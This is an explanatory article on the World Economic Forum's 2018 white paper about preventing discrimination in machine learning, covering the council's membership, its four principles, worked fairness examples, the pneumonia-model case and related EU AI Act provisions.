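# The World Economic Forum's Council on Human Rights and Its 2018 White Paper on Discrimination in Machine Learning

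## The council and the writing of the paper

The World Economic Forum's white paper *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning* is about software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release from prison. It advises companies on how to keep such software from treating some groups of people worse than others, based on four principles: active inclusion, fairness, a right to understanding, and access to redress (correction of a wrongful decision, or compensation for it). A council of outside experts produced the paper for the Forum, which published it on 12 March 2018 and announced it to the press the next day.

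Machine learning software derives its decision rule from past examples, called training data, instead of having a programmer write the rule by hand. Erica Kochi (2018), in *This is how we can teach machines not to discriminate*, an article that accompanied the paper, emphasized prediction, writing that machines "learn from vast quantities of data and use those lessons to make predictions". A bank that wants to predict who will repay might supply its records of old loans, including how each one ended. The software then computes which combinations of facts went with repayment, a rule that often nobody at the bank could have stated.

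The law forbids unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as sex, race or disability. The list varies by country, which is a difficulty for a paper addressed to companies everywhere. A system can also disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, which is a concern throughout *The Toronto Declaration*, a 2018 statement by human rights groups, as well.

The last term is human rights due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and reporting harm it may do to human rights. It resembles the due diligence a buyer carries out before an acquisition, except that it concerns risks to other people rather than to the company. The idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council (an intergovernmental body unconnected with the Forum's similarly named council) adopted in 2011. De Schutter (2021) recalled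 in *Towards a social economy* that many countries then used the principles as the template for national plans. In the white paper's version, which Analytics India Magazine repeated, companies take "ongoing, proactive, and reactive steps" to avoid causing or contributing to abuses. A single check before launch would not meet the "ongoing" requirement.

### The Forum and its councils

The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit organisation based just outside Geneva, known mostly for its January meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos. In CEO Middle East's *Making the world a better place*, Mirek Dusek, a member of the Forum's executive committee, described its Global Future Councils as an advisory board to the Forum. The Forum has no power to make law, and companies are not required to follow the councils' papers.

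The councils date from 2016 and followed an older set, the Global Agenda Councils. The World Economic Forum's *United Arab Emirates to Host Annual Meeting for Shaping the Future 2016* (2016) announced a meeting in Dubai that would build on the older councils' work. More than 700 experts came that November, according to the Forum's *Forward Thinking* (2016). Their task was to prepare for what the Forum calls the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the convergence of digital, physical and biological technologies. The phrase later became part of one council's name. By the following year there were 35 councils, according to the Forum's *The World in 2030* (2017), or roughly twenty people each if the total number of experts had stayed the same.

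For the term from March 2025 to December 2026, the concept note in the World Economic Forum's *The Network of Global Future Councils* still provides for about twenty experts to a council, with two co-chairs who are eminent in the field and a Forum employee who manages the council's operations and deliverables. The whole network meets once a year in the United Arab Emirates. Members join by invitation for two years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils*. Membership was also by invitation in 2018, when the Oxford Internet Institute called the councils "invite-only" in *OII faculty to join World Economic Forum's Global Futures Councils* (2018), a notice of two appointments that September.

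The Forum chose the people who produced the white paper, and their term ended in the year they published it. The council therefore had little time to find out whether any company had adopted its principles, and even less to revise them.

The Forum also attaches disclaimers to what it publishes. Kochi's article appeared on its site a second time as the World Economic Forum's *Here's how we teach machines to be fair* (2018), with the usual notice that the views are the author's alone. The World Economic Forum's *Civil Society in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), published the following January, opens by saying that the Forum facilitated and endorsed the process, but that the results do not necessarily represent its views or those of its members. Readers who cite a council paper as the position of the Forum or its large member companies are therefore claiming more than the Forum does.

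### Who wrote it

In its press release of 13 March, the World Economic Forum (2018) credited *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning* to its Global Future Council on Human Rights. The page for the paper from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, also names the council, with the dates 2016-2018, and describes its members as leading experts from universities, civil society and industry. A Canadian library record for the paper lists the Forum as sole author, so citations copied from it omit the council.

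Kochi and Michael Posner co-chaired the council. Kochi co-founded UNICEF Innovation, the agency's technology unit, and did much of the public explaining. Besides the article for the Forum, Kochi wrote one for the news site Quartz on what technology companies could do. Posner is a professor of ethics and finance at New York University's Stern School of Business, where he directs a centre for business and human rights. Both answered questions in *A glimpse into the future of human rights*, where the Forum introduced them as the council's co-chairs.

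Posner led the advocacy organisation Human Rights First from 1978 to 2009 and then served until 2013 as the US assistant secretary of state responsible for human rights, according to the biography attached to another copy of that interview (Posner, *A glimpse into the future of human rights*). He also chaired the Forum's earlier Global Agenda Council on Human Rights, so there was some continuity between the old councils and the new. When presenting the paper, neither the Forum nor UNICEF attributed any part of the text to Posner or Kochi, though its reliance on human rights due diligence may come from Posner, whose field that is, and its interest in poorer countries from Kochi.

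The rest of the membership is harder to establish. In its press release, the Forum quoted Kochi and Nicholas Davis, then its head of society and innovation, but it listed no other members and did not identify the drafters. UNICEF's description gives only the kinds of expert involved. The public announcements therefore give no basis for naming any person or company as an author beyond the two chairs.

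### One council, several names

The council goes by more than one name, but most of the variation is unimportant. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils Ends with Pledge* (2017), issued when the Dubai meeting closed in November 2017, uses "Council on the Future of Human Rights", the name also used for the interview with Kochi and Posner. The same announcement lists a "Council on the Future of Cities and Urbanization" and another on the future of the environment, so the wording seems to reflect a house style of the period rather than a separate body.

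Explore AI Ethics, a third-party directory, has an entry titled *Global Future Council on Human Rights and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. According to its mission statement, which is written in the future tense, the council "will work in this direction", with forecasts of what new technologies may do to human rights and recommendations for the people who develop them. The entry has no date and no list of members.

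The Forum ran a council of that name. Wafa Ben-Hassine, a lawyer formerly with the digital rights organisation Access Now, is listed as a former co-chair in her Forum biography, the World Economic Forum's *Wafa Ben-Hassine*. What must be an older version on the Forum's Japanese site, also the World Economic Forum's *Wafa Ben-Hassine*, lists her as the current co-chair, after she had left Access Now. Her fellow chair was probably Sherif Elsayed-Ali, who founded Amnesty International's technology programme and then moved to the company Element AI. A speaker's biography, RightsCon's *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, describes him as co-chair of a Forum council "on human rights and technology". He also mentions a co-chairmanship in the World Economic Forum's *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, but doesn't name the council. This is a reasonable guess, because the titles are similar and each council has two chairs.

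Kochi and Posner held both chairs in 2016-2018, so Ben-Hassine must have held hers in another term. New members were joining the network by September 2018, in time for the Dubai meeting of nearly 700 experts described in the World Economic Forum's *Making the Future Work for Humanity* (2018). The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford academics join distinguished World Economic Forum (WEF) Global Future Councils* (2019) announced further appointments for 2019-2020, three of them from Oxford. The next term began in October 2020, with 40 councils and more than 1,000 experts according to Modern Diplomacy's *40 Global Future Councils Launched to Help Shape the Great Reset* (2020), and its human rights council had different chairs again. Ben-Hassine therefore most likely held her chair between the end of the 2016-2018 term and October 2020.

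The exact dates and members of the Council on Human Rights and the Fourth Industrial Revolution remain unknown, as does whether the Forum considered it a new council or the old one with a longer title. This uncertainty matters little for the white paper. Crediting the paper to this council is probably a mistake, because the council had different leadership and most likely began work after the paper was published.

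The council of October 2020 went back to the short name, which adds to the confusion. John Morrison, head of the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), chaired it with Julia Olofsson of the IKEA Group. When it announced the appointment, IHRB (2020) listed 29 further members, including Posner but not Kochi. At least eleven of the 29 came from companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Coca-Cola. The list is not a reliable guide to who wrote the 2018 paper, since independent evidence places only Posner on both councils.

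The newer council also had a different subject. IHRB described its purpose as helping companies to speak up for human rights in their communities. According to the later mission statement in the World Economic Forum's *Previous Global Future Council on Human Rights*, the council was trying to put company directors in touch with the people their businesses affect. Neither description mentions machine learning. The latest article that the World Economic Forum lists for this council is from December 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* lists 37 councils for the current term, including one on artificial general intelligence but none with human rights in its title.

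### How the council worked

On 12 November 2017, in its closing announcement from Dubai, the World Economic Forum reported that the council had designed four guiding principles for human rights in machine learning. They were the same four that the white paper proposed in March 2018, with almost the same labels. The announcement called the last one "Access to remedy/redress". It is "Access to Remedy" in the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report outlines recommendations on integrating human rights into machine learning*, and "access to redress" in the Forum's press release. Reporters saw none of the discussion in Dubai because the individual council meetings were closed to the press, according to the development news site Devex.

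According to the World Economic Forum's press release, the council based the paper on research and on interviews with people from industry, universities and the human rights field, held over several months, after a long consultation period. In the release, the Forum did not say how many interviews there were, which countries and companies they covered, how the council chose the people it spoke to, or who commented on drafts. The principles were in place by November, but it is unclear from the Forum's description whether the interviews helped shape them or were held afterwards to collect reactions.

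The World Economic Forum stated that consultations for its January 2019 report on civil society had begun in October 2017 and that 154 civil society leaders and experts had taken part in 63 interviews and four workshops. The Forum's Society and Innovation team, which Davis headed when he helped launch the white paper, ran the project.

The white paper is best read as the considered judgement of a group of specialists. Its interviews cannot show how common discrimination by machines was in 2018, or whether the measures it recommends reduce it. The council proposed its principles "drawing on existing work", according to the extracts at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and did not present them as findings from fieldwork.

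Machine learning affects many human rights, including privacy. According to the same extracts, the council chose to focus on discrimination because of "growing evidence of its salience" for many kinds of business around the world. That reason is centred on companies, since a lender, an insurer or a recruiter in almost any country might run into the problem. It fits less well with criminal justice, one of the examples in the Forum's press release, where a company may build the software but courts and police forces make the decisions.

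## How the paper says machine learning comes to discriminate

Lenders and employers were sorting applicants by formula long before machine learning, but the council said the newer software needed a separate paper because of its ubiquity, complexity, exclusiveness and opacity.

Older systems relied on if/then rules, as OpenGov Asia explained in its summary of the white paper. A clerk can read a rule such as "if the applicant has missed two payments, refuse", and the applicant can dispute it. A machine learning model may combine hundreds of facts, with the effect of each depending on the others, and then even its developers have trouble working out why an applicant was refused. Opacity comes both from this complexity and from commercial secrecy, which is older than machine learning, since a bank could always keep a simple scorecard secret.

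Exclusiveness concerns who gets to build the systems. According to OpenGov Asia, the council described the developers as small, homogenous teams, most often of men, working with datasets that are expensive to collect or buy. Many companies, public bodies and civil society groups therefore cannot take part. Open data has helped, but the owners of large private datasets keep their advantage. The link to discrimination is indirect. Outsiders without data can't easily test a system or build a fairer rival.

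Hall, writing in Coaching at Work, quoted the council on machine learning's "greater complexity, opaqueness, ubiquity". A summary of the World Economic Forum paper on citi.io adds only that such systems are everywhere, especially in the United States and Europe. Their wide use matters because a fault in software that many employers buy can shut the same person out of all of them, whereas a prejudiced manager affects one office.

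In the extracts at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the council wrote that machine learning can take some of the prejudice out of human decisions if people design and use it well. A fair test would therefore compare a model with the loan officer or recruiter it replaces, but most of the council's published examples lack that comparison.

### Faults in the data

Some people are missing from the training data. OpenGov Asia mentioned residents of rural areas in low-income countries, who generate few digital records, and people who have opted out of sharing theirs. If an employer's data links good employees with busy, influential social media accounts, a model trained on that data might reject applicants who come from poorer backgrounds or are cautious about posting.

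*Making Data Work for Women*, which reports on a project that audited lenders' data in India, Mexico and Colombia, describes women's "low data footprint" as self-reinforcing because women seek credit less often, which further reduces their access to it. Some lenders try to get around this problem by using other kinds of data. For *The Gendered Algorithm*, Smith (2025) interviewed leaders, investors and data scientists at companies whose apps score people from their mobile phone data, with the aim of lending to groups that banks have left out. The same technology can therefore widen access to credit, although it cannot score people who don't have a phone.

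A model can also learn to discriminate from records of past decisions. If a firm has promoted women less often than men, and a model learns from its promotions what a good employee looks like, the model will rate women as worse hires. The records accurately show who was promoted, but they are a poor measure of ability. Collecting more data may help when people are missing from it, but more promotion records from the same firm would only repeat the old pattern.

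### Faults of design and use

Even good data do not guarantee a fair result, in the council's view. OpenGov Asia listed five ways in which design or use could introduce discrimination:

- choosing the wrong model, or the wrong data
- building in features that discriminate inadvertently
- leaving humans out of the process
- using unpredictable and inscrutable systems
- discriminating on purpose, with nobody checking

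The items overlap. A lack of oversight and an inscrutable model mainly keep people from noticing a bias, rather than introducing one. As an example of deliberate discrimination, Sinha, in *How To Make Machine Learning More Human*, described employers who use machine learning to identify women likely to become pregnant so they can avoid hiring them. Better engineering wouldn't prevent this, because the software is working as its owner intended.

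The Indian mortgage case illustrates the first fault, and Kochi described it most fully in the Quartz article. Kochi wrote that more than a dozen European banks already used machine learning to predict which customers would leave or default, then asked readers to imagine an engineer in India whose system gives income more weight than punctual repayment. Women there have historically earned less than men, so the system would rate them less creditworthy even if they repaid more reliably.

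In an invented example, a woman scores 40 out of 100 for income and 95 for her payment record, and a man scores 70 for each. A model that doesn't use sex as an input gives income a weight of 0.7 and payment record a weight of 0.3, so she gets 56.5 and he gets 70. A bank with a cut-off of 60 refuses her and accepts him. If the engineer swaps the weights, her score rises to 78.5, his stays at 70, and both get the loan.

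The example is odd, though, because machine learning software normally derives its weights from the training data. An engineer who sets them by hand is building something closer to an old scorecard. If the software were trained to predict repayment, and women's payment records predicted it better than income, training should give those records more weight. The scenario becomes plausible if the bank trains the model to predict the wrong thing, such as income or the size of loan a customer can carry, or if its records contain few women. Kochi hinted at this by remarking that the model might be "accurate" about who earns the most. The example is an easy case because the fairer model is also the better predictor.

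There is some evidence for the premise that women repay better. Women's World Banking's *In a world of gender bias, Lendingkart’s AI-based credit model stands apart* puts the market average for bad loans at 7 percent among men and 4 percent among women. At Lendingkart, an Indian online lender to small businesses, men and women repaid at the same rate, and gender had almost no effect on loan size or interest. Lendingkart is only one lender, and the figures do not come from mortgages. Still, a real Indian credit model did not produce the result Kochi feared, at least in the terms borrowers received.

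### Why the council worried about poorer countries

Most stories about discriminatory software came from the United States and Europe, but the council thought the danger was greater in low- and middle-income countries. According to OpenGov Asia, the council reasoned that inequalities run deeper there, training data are scarcer, and governments regulate less.

Indonesia is the example for inequality. According to Kochi's article for the World Economic Forum, access to higher education is fairly even across the country, but the ten best universities are all on Java and draw most of their students from there. A firm that trains software to screen applicants by education may therefore exclude people from poorer islands such as Papua. Because the islands differ ethnically as well as economically, a preference for certain universities also favors some ethnic groups over others. Lawyers call this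 disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more than another. A recruiter who read applications by hand and favored famous universities would produce the same effect, but software would apply the preference more consistently and to more people.

The Mexican case is about health insurance. According to the same article, most Mexicans can get good healthcare only through private insurance, and at least two multinational insurers in the country were using machine learning to become more efficient and profitable. Kochi asked readers to imagine such companies searching shopping histories and public records for signs of poor health, then charging the riskiest customers more, so that the poorest and sickest would lose their cover.

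This case does not fit the list of five faults well. Even if the insurer's predictions were correct, its data complete and its staff attentive, sick people would still be priced out. The harm comes from using an accurate prediction in a country with few alternatives to private cover. Weak regulation therefore matters more here than any defect in the model, which supports the council's point about poorer countries but not its emphasis on technical faults. The Indonesian and Mexican cases give reasons to expect a greater risk in poorer countries, but they do not measure whether it is in fact greater.

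### Which of the examples happened

BenefitsPRO (2018) noted that the white paper mixed real-life examples with "what-if" scenarios. The two are easy to confuse because the scenarios contain real facts. European banks did use machine learning, Java does have the leading universities, and the insurers were at work in Mexico, but the refused mortgages, the rejected Papuans and the unaffordable premiums are imagined.

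The World Economic Forum (2018) blurred the difference further in its press release. It promised "recent examples of how machine learning has failed to prevent discrimination" and then offered rural loan applicants who "could be unfairly excluded", criminal justice data that "may be biased" and recruitment software that "might filter out" people from poorer backgrounds. These are reasonable warnings, but the Forum named no system, place or affected person for any of them, so a reader should not cite them as incidents. Another of Kochi's examples, the Chinese plan to score citizens, had been reported as a real project, though Kochi acknowledged that few details were public and left open what its effects would be.

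In 2015 the image recognition in Google Photos labelled a black man and his friend as gorillas, according to ITPro's *World Economic Forum lambasts AI bias*. The article also cited a Wired report that Google had blocked search terms for primates instead of fixing the fault. The incident is good evidence that a large company can release a system that fails badly for one group, but it is weaker evidence about loans or jobs, since the software only labelled pictures and nobody's application depended on it.

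Kochi also stated as fact that predictive policing tools had amplified racial bias and that hiring platforms had kept people with disabilities out of work. *2.4.1 Non-discrimination and the Prevention of Bias* gives an example of the second problem. Kyle Behm, a high-achieving American student, failed to get a minimum-wage job after an automated personality test reportedly "red-lighted" him. An automated test need not involve machine learning, so even this case supports the worry about automated decisions in general better than the worry about machine learning.

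*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, may eventually provide firmer evidence. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's AI screening tools discriminate by disability, age and race, and that they led to his rejection from over 100 jobs. IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026) reported that the suit became a collective action in May 2025 and was still ongoing a year later. The allegations are unproven, but if they hold up, the case would show why the council worried about ubiquity, since one supplier's software would have screened the same applicant for many employers.

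### The pneumonia model

Sinha's retelling of the white paper includes a well-documented medical example, in which the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center "used" machine learning to find pneumonia patients who could safely go home. The model recommended sending home patients with asthma because few of them had developed complications. Doctors knew that complications were rare only because they routinely put such patients in intensive care.

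The original account is more reassuring about what happened to patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Neural networks, which are hard to interpret, were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

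A third method, less accurate than the networks, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks might contain, so they rejected the networks as too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. That model had the asthma error too, but in a single weight that they could change. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, confirmed that the team never deployed the neural network. Neither account reports that anyone sent an asthma patient home on a model's advice.

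Caruana and colleagues then went back to the records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 percent had died, with a newer kind of readable model. It gives each fact its own curve and adds the results:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(heart rate) + …

with further terms for a few pairs of facts. The score is in log-odds, so an extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A doctor can look at the asthma term alone, see that it is negative, and set it to zero or redraw it. The model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, so being readable cost it no accuracy on these data. It also revealed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma.

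Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argued that the model had estimated a different probability from the one its users needed. The training data could show how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the doctors needed to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients, but for asthmatics they were far apart. Lasko and colleagues criticised the 2015 study for adjusting the asthma term instead of drawing attention to the failed assumption. But Caruana had come close to their position in 2017, observing that the same prediction would suit an insurer setting prices but endanger patients if a hospital used it to decide whom to admit.

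The pneumonia model is therefore a poor example of discrimination. It could have harmed people with a particular illness, but the misleading pattern arose because doctors had treated them especially well. As in the case of the women passed over for promotion, the records show how an institution treated people, and a model trained on them reproduces the effects of that treatment as if they were traits of the people themselves. The pneumonia case is also decent evidence for the council's worry about inscrutable systems, because the researchers caught the error only when a readable method happened to reveal it.

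### Later evidence from lending

Deleting asthma from the data would not have solved the problem, and Caruana thought deleting race or gender would not solve discrimination either. Caruana preferred to keep such variables, see what the model does with them, and then correct the model. Many lenders instead remove the protected characteristic.

In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) challenged that practice, which they call "fairness through blindness", by auditing a Taiwanese credit-default dataset. They removed the explicit protected attributes, applied standard fairness corrections and examined the gender bias that remained. They call the mechanism proxy leakage, meaning that other facts in a borrower's file carry information about sex. Those facts are examples of the council's inadvertently discriminatory features, here in a conventional credit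 model rather than a language model.

*Predictably unequal*, a study of American mortgages, reports that the gains from machine learning went disproportionately to racial groups that were already better off, which supports the council's general concern. But most of the effect came from the flexibility of the newer models, not from proxies for race. An older model might assume that risk falls steadily as income rises, whereas a flexible one can follow a more irregular relationship and so reclassify some borrowers as safer and others as riskier. When more of the borrowers who benefit belong to one group, the gap widens, even if the data are unbiased, the engineers are careful and no variable stands in for race. Removing proxies would leave most of that gap in place, and a lender would have to decide whether more accurate predictions justify it.

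## The four principles and what each requires

The council addressed its four principles to businesses because it thought regulation tends to lag behind technology, as OpenGov Asia reported, and it did not want companies to wait for new rules. Each principle is only a sentence or two long. The council used "must" in three of them and the softer "should consider" for fairness, though the difference has no legal weight.

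### Active inclusion

As OpenGov Asia words it, development and design "must actively seek a diversity of input", especially on the norms and values of the populations a system's output will affect. This wording doesn't specify who must seek that input. For hiring software, it could be the supplier that builds it or the employer that uses it, and the employer probably knows more about the applicants.

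The principle addresses the council's concern about small, homogenous teams, and it might also help people missing from the data. An Indonesian recruiter that spoke to applicants from Papua before training its software could learn that a preference for Javanese universities would shut most of them out. The principle would not oblige the recruiter to drop the preference, though, because it only requires companies to seek input.

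Local norms can also be discriminatory. Suppose many people in a lender's market believe that a married woman should not borrow without her husband's approval. A lender that built this into its software would respect the population's values but discriminate against women. The council presumably meant human rights standards to take precedence, since Kochi called for compliance with them in the World Economic Forum's press release, but the principle doesn't rank them against local norms.

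### Consent, and testing for bias

Sinha's summary of active inclusion adds a rule that individuals must consent before AI systems can use "protected or sensitive variables", or their personal data, to make decisions. The rule is not in OpenGov Asia's fuller account of the principles, the extracts at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, or the Forum's press release. Because it appears in only one summary, it is safer not to cite it as the council's position.

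If companies did follow the rule, it could make discrimination harder to find. To learn whether a lender refuses reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from another, somebody has to know the applicants' ethnicity. Navya and colleagues could measure the gender bias left in their credit data only because the dataset recorded each borrower's sex. Asking for consent doesn't fully solve this, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Applicants who expect discrimination have a good reason to withhold their ethnicity, and the test would then miss some of the people it is meant to protect.

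Read literally, Sinha's rule covers only the use of data "to make decisions", so a company could still test a finished model. Correcting the model would be harder, because some corrections use the protected characteristic during training, and others set a different cut-off for each group, which uses the characteristic in the decision itself.

Michael Veale and Reuben Binns (2017) took up this problem in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, which offers three ways for a company to work without collecting sensitive data itself:

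- A trusted third party holds the data, checks the company's decisions against them, and helps it build fairness into the model.
- Organisations share what they have learned about where unfairness arises in a given field, so that a newcomer knows what to look for.
- Analysts search the data they do have for clusters of similar people, or approximate the model with a simpler one that people can read, and use the results to decide what to test.

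Only the first would directly measure a gap between ethnic groups. The other two give a company reasons to suspect one. That is still better than knowing nothing, but a company that prefers not to find a problem could easily investigate no further.

The European Union instead lets companies use sensitive data under certain conditions. Its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The stated reason is that deployers' actions and systems outside the high-risk category can also cause bias.

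The conditions require a company to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also limit who can access the data it uses and how they are reused, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In January 2026, two EU data protection bodies recommended allowing such processing only when "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review. The adopted text uses those words for both the old and the new beneficiaries.

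The company may not let the sensitive data be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". This condition is hard to reconcile with Veale and Binns's first proposal, because it seems to rule out giving the data to an independent body for testing. A third party that gathered the data itself would need another legal basis. The article also does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias, though it removes an excuse for not doing so.

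Some tests do not require the special permission. The EU's special categories of data include ethnicity, health and religion, but not sex. A European bank worried about the kind of bias in Kochi's mortgage example could compare men and women under the ordinary rules for personal data.

### Fairness

The people who conceive, develop and implement a system should consider which definition of fairness best applies to their context, then prioritise it in the system's architecture and its evaluation metrics. Sinha's summary mentions the prioritising but omits the choice of definition, which is the hardest part.

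A company can build a definition of fairness into the architecture by adding a penalty during training when the software's mistakes fall more heavily on one group, though this sacrifices some accuracy. To build the definition into the evaluation, the company reports results for each group separately, because a good average can hide a bad result for a minority. Both are feasible once the company has picked a definition, but reasonable definitions can be incompatible with one another.

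Take two groups of 100 loan applicants and a model that flags likely defaulters, whom the bank then refuses:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 40 | 16 |
| Good payers the model flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of defaulters the model catches | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flagged applicants who would default | 80% | 80% |
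| Share of good payers the bank wrongly refuses | 20% | 5% |

The bank can correctly say that the model treats the groups alike, because it catches the same share of defaulters in each and the applicants it flags are equally likely to default in each. But a good payer in the first group can object, also correctly, that she is four times as likely to be refused a loan as a good payer in the second.

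Better engineering cannot remove the gap while the other figures stay as they are. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which appeared a year before the white paper, Alexandra Chouldechova set out an identity that links the four quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the share of the group who would default.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
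- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters the model misses.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers the model wrongly flags.

The formula comes from counting the people in each category. In a group of N people, pN would default, and the model flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, gives the number of good payers the model flags. Dividing the result by (1 − p)N, the total number of good payers, gives the FPR.

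In the example, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for both groups, so the second and third factors are 0.25 and 0.8 in each. Only the first factor differs, at 50/50 = 1 for the first group and 20/80 = 0.25 for the second. The FPR is therefore 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the second.

The bank could lower the first group's rate to 5 percent, but if flags must still be right 80 percent of the time, the model would catch only 10 of the group's 50 defaulters instead of 40. Or the bank could raise the second group's rate to 20 percent by refusing 16 good payers instead of 4, which would make the rates equal but help nobody. The conflict goes away if both groups default at the same rate or if the model never flags a good payer. Lenders shouldn't expect a perfect model, but a more accurate one narrows the gap.

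Another definition of fairness, the closest to the idea of disparate impact, requires equal acceptance rates. The bank fails this test too, because it accepts 50 people from the first group and 80 from the second. To pass, it would have to refuse more good payers in the second group or lend to more defaulters in the first.

Chouldechova was writing about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that one such tool, COMPAS, wrongly marked black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, COMPAS could not have met both definitions without being far more accurate. According to OpenGov Asia, the council's own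 examples include systems that disproportionately identify people of colour as higher risk, but that description doesn't establish which definition such a system fails.

The council conceded that there is more than one definition of fairness by telling developers to choose one. Neither OpenGov Asia nor the published extracts mention a warning that satisfying one definition may mean violating another, so the council seems to have acknowledged this conflict only implicitly, if at all. Kochi's mortgage example is too clear-cut to show the conflict.

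OpenGov Asia also reported no method for choosing a measure, and nothing about who decides if the engineers, the bank and the applicants disagree. Active inclusion might help, because people from the first group would probably care most about the false refusals, and a bank that consulted them would at least have to explain why it preferred another measure.

In practice, a lender also rarely knows its false positive rate, because it cannot see which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can estimate the rate from similar borrowers it accepted, or lend to a few applicants the model rejected and see whether they repay. Without methods like these, a bank that defines fairness as equal false positive rates has no direct way to check whether it meets that definition.

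### Right to understanding

This principle requires a company to disclose when machine learning is involved in a decision that affects someone's rights. The system must be able to explain its decisions in a way that end users can understand and a competent human authority can review. If that is impossible and human rights are at stake, leaders in the design, deployment and regulation of the technology must question whether to use it.

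Disclosure is easier than explanation, and a sentence on an application form might be enough. Explanation is harder because it has to serve two audiences. A refused borrower wants to know what counted against her and what she could change, while a reviewer wants to know whether the refusals follow a pattern. "Your income was too low" may be true, and even useful to the borrower, without showing that the income rule turns away more women than men.

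A short explanation of a complicated model simplifies it, and a poor one can mislead. The pneumonia researchers avoided this problem by using a readable model. Readable models won't work for every task, but a company should try one before claiming that explanation is impossible. Commercial secrecy doesn't make explanation impossible, since a company can choose to give up that secrecy.

The third part is the boldest, because it raises the possibility of not using the technology. But the council asked leaders only to "question" its use. A company could question a system, decide it is too profitable to abandon, and still have complied. The principle works only if leaders are willing to give up a system, as the pneumonia researchers were with their neural networks.

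European law has since made part of this a right. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies to decisions that a deployer takes based on output from the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing for life and health insurance, so software like that in the council's Indian, Indonesian and Mexican examples would probably be covered if companies used it in the EU.

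Article 86 is clearer than the white paper about who must give the explanation: a refused applicant goes to the bank, not to the bank's software supplier. In other respects it is narrower. The deployer has to explain the system's role only if the person asks, and need not explain how the model reached its result. The article doesn't require a competent authority to review the explanation, or require anyone to reconsider a system that nobody can explain.

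On paper, the right in Article 86 already applies. The Act's general application date is 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendment did not change Article 86. The law firm Steptoe noted that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date. It is unclear whether an applicant can use a right about high-risk systems before the classification takes effect. One could argue that the annex already identifies the systems, but a bank could reply that none of them is legally high-risk yet. It is safer to expect Article 86 to have little practical force until December 2027.

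Two further details weaken the right to an explanation under Article 86. First, the Act requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, but this duty is among the postponed rules, so for now a person may not know there is anything to ask about. Second, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged may therefore not have to comply with Article 86 for years. Older EU data protection law partly fills the gap by entitling people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions.

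### Access to redress

Leaders, designers and developers must give people who suffer disparate impacts visible ways to seek redress, and must set up processes to redress discriminatory outputs promptly. Sinha's version goes further and makes developers responsible for the "use and actions" of their systems. This would be a heavy burden for a supplier whose customers use its software in ways it never intended.

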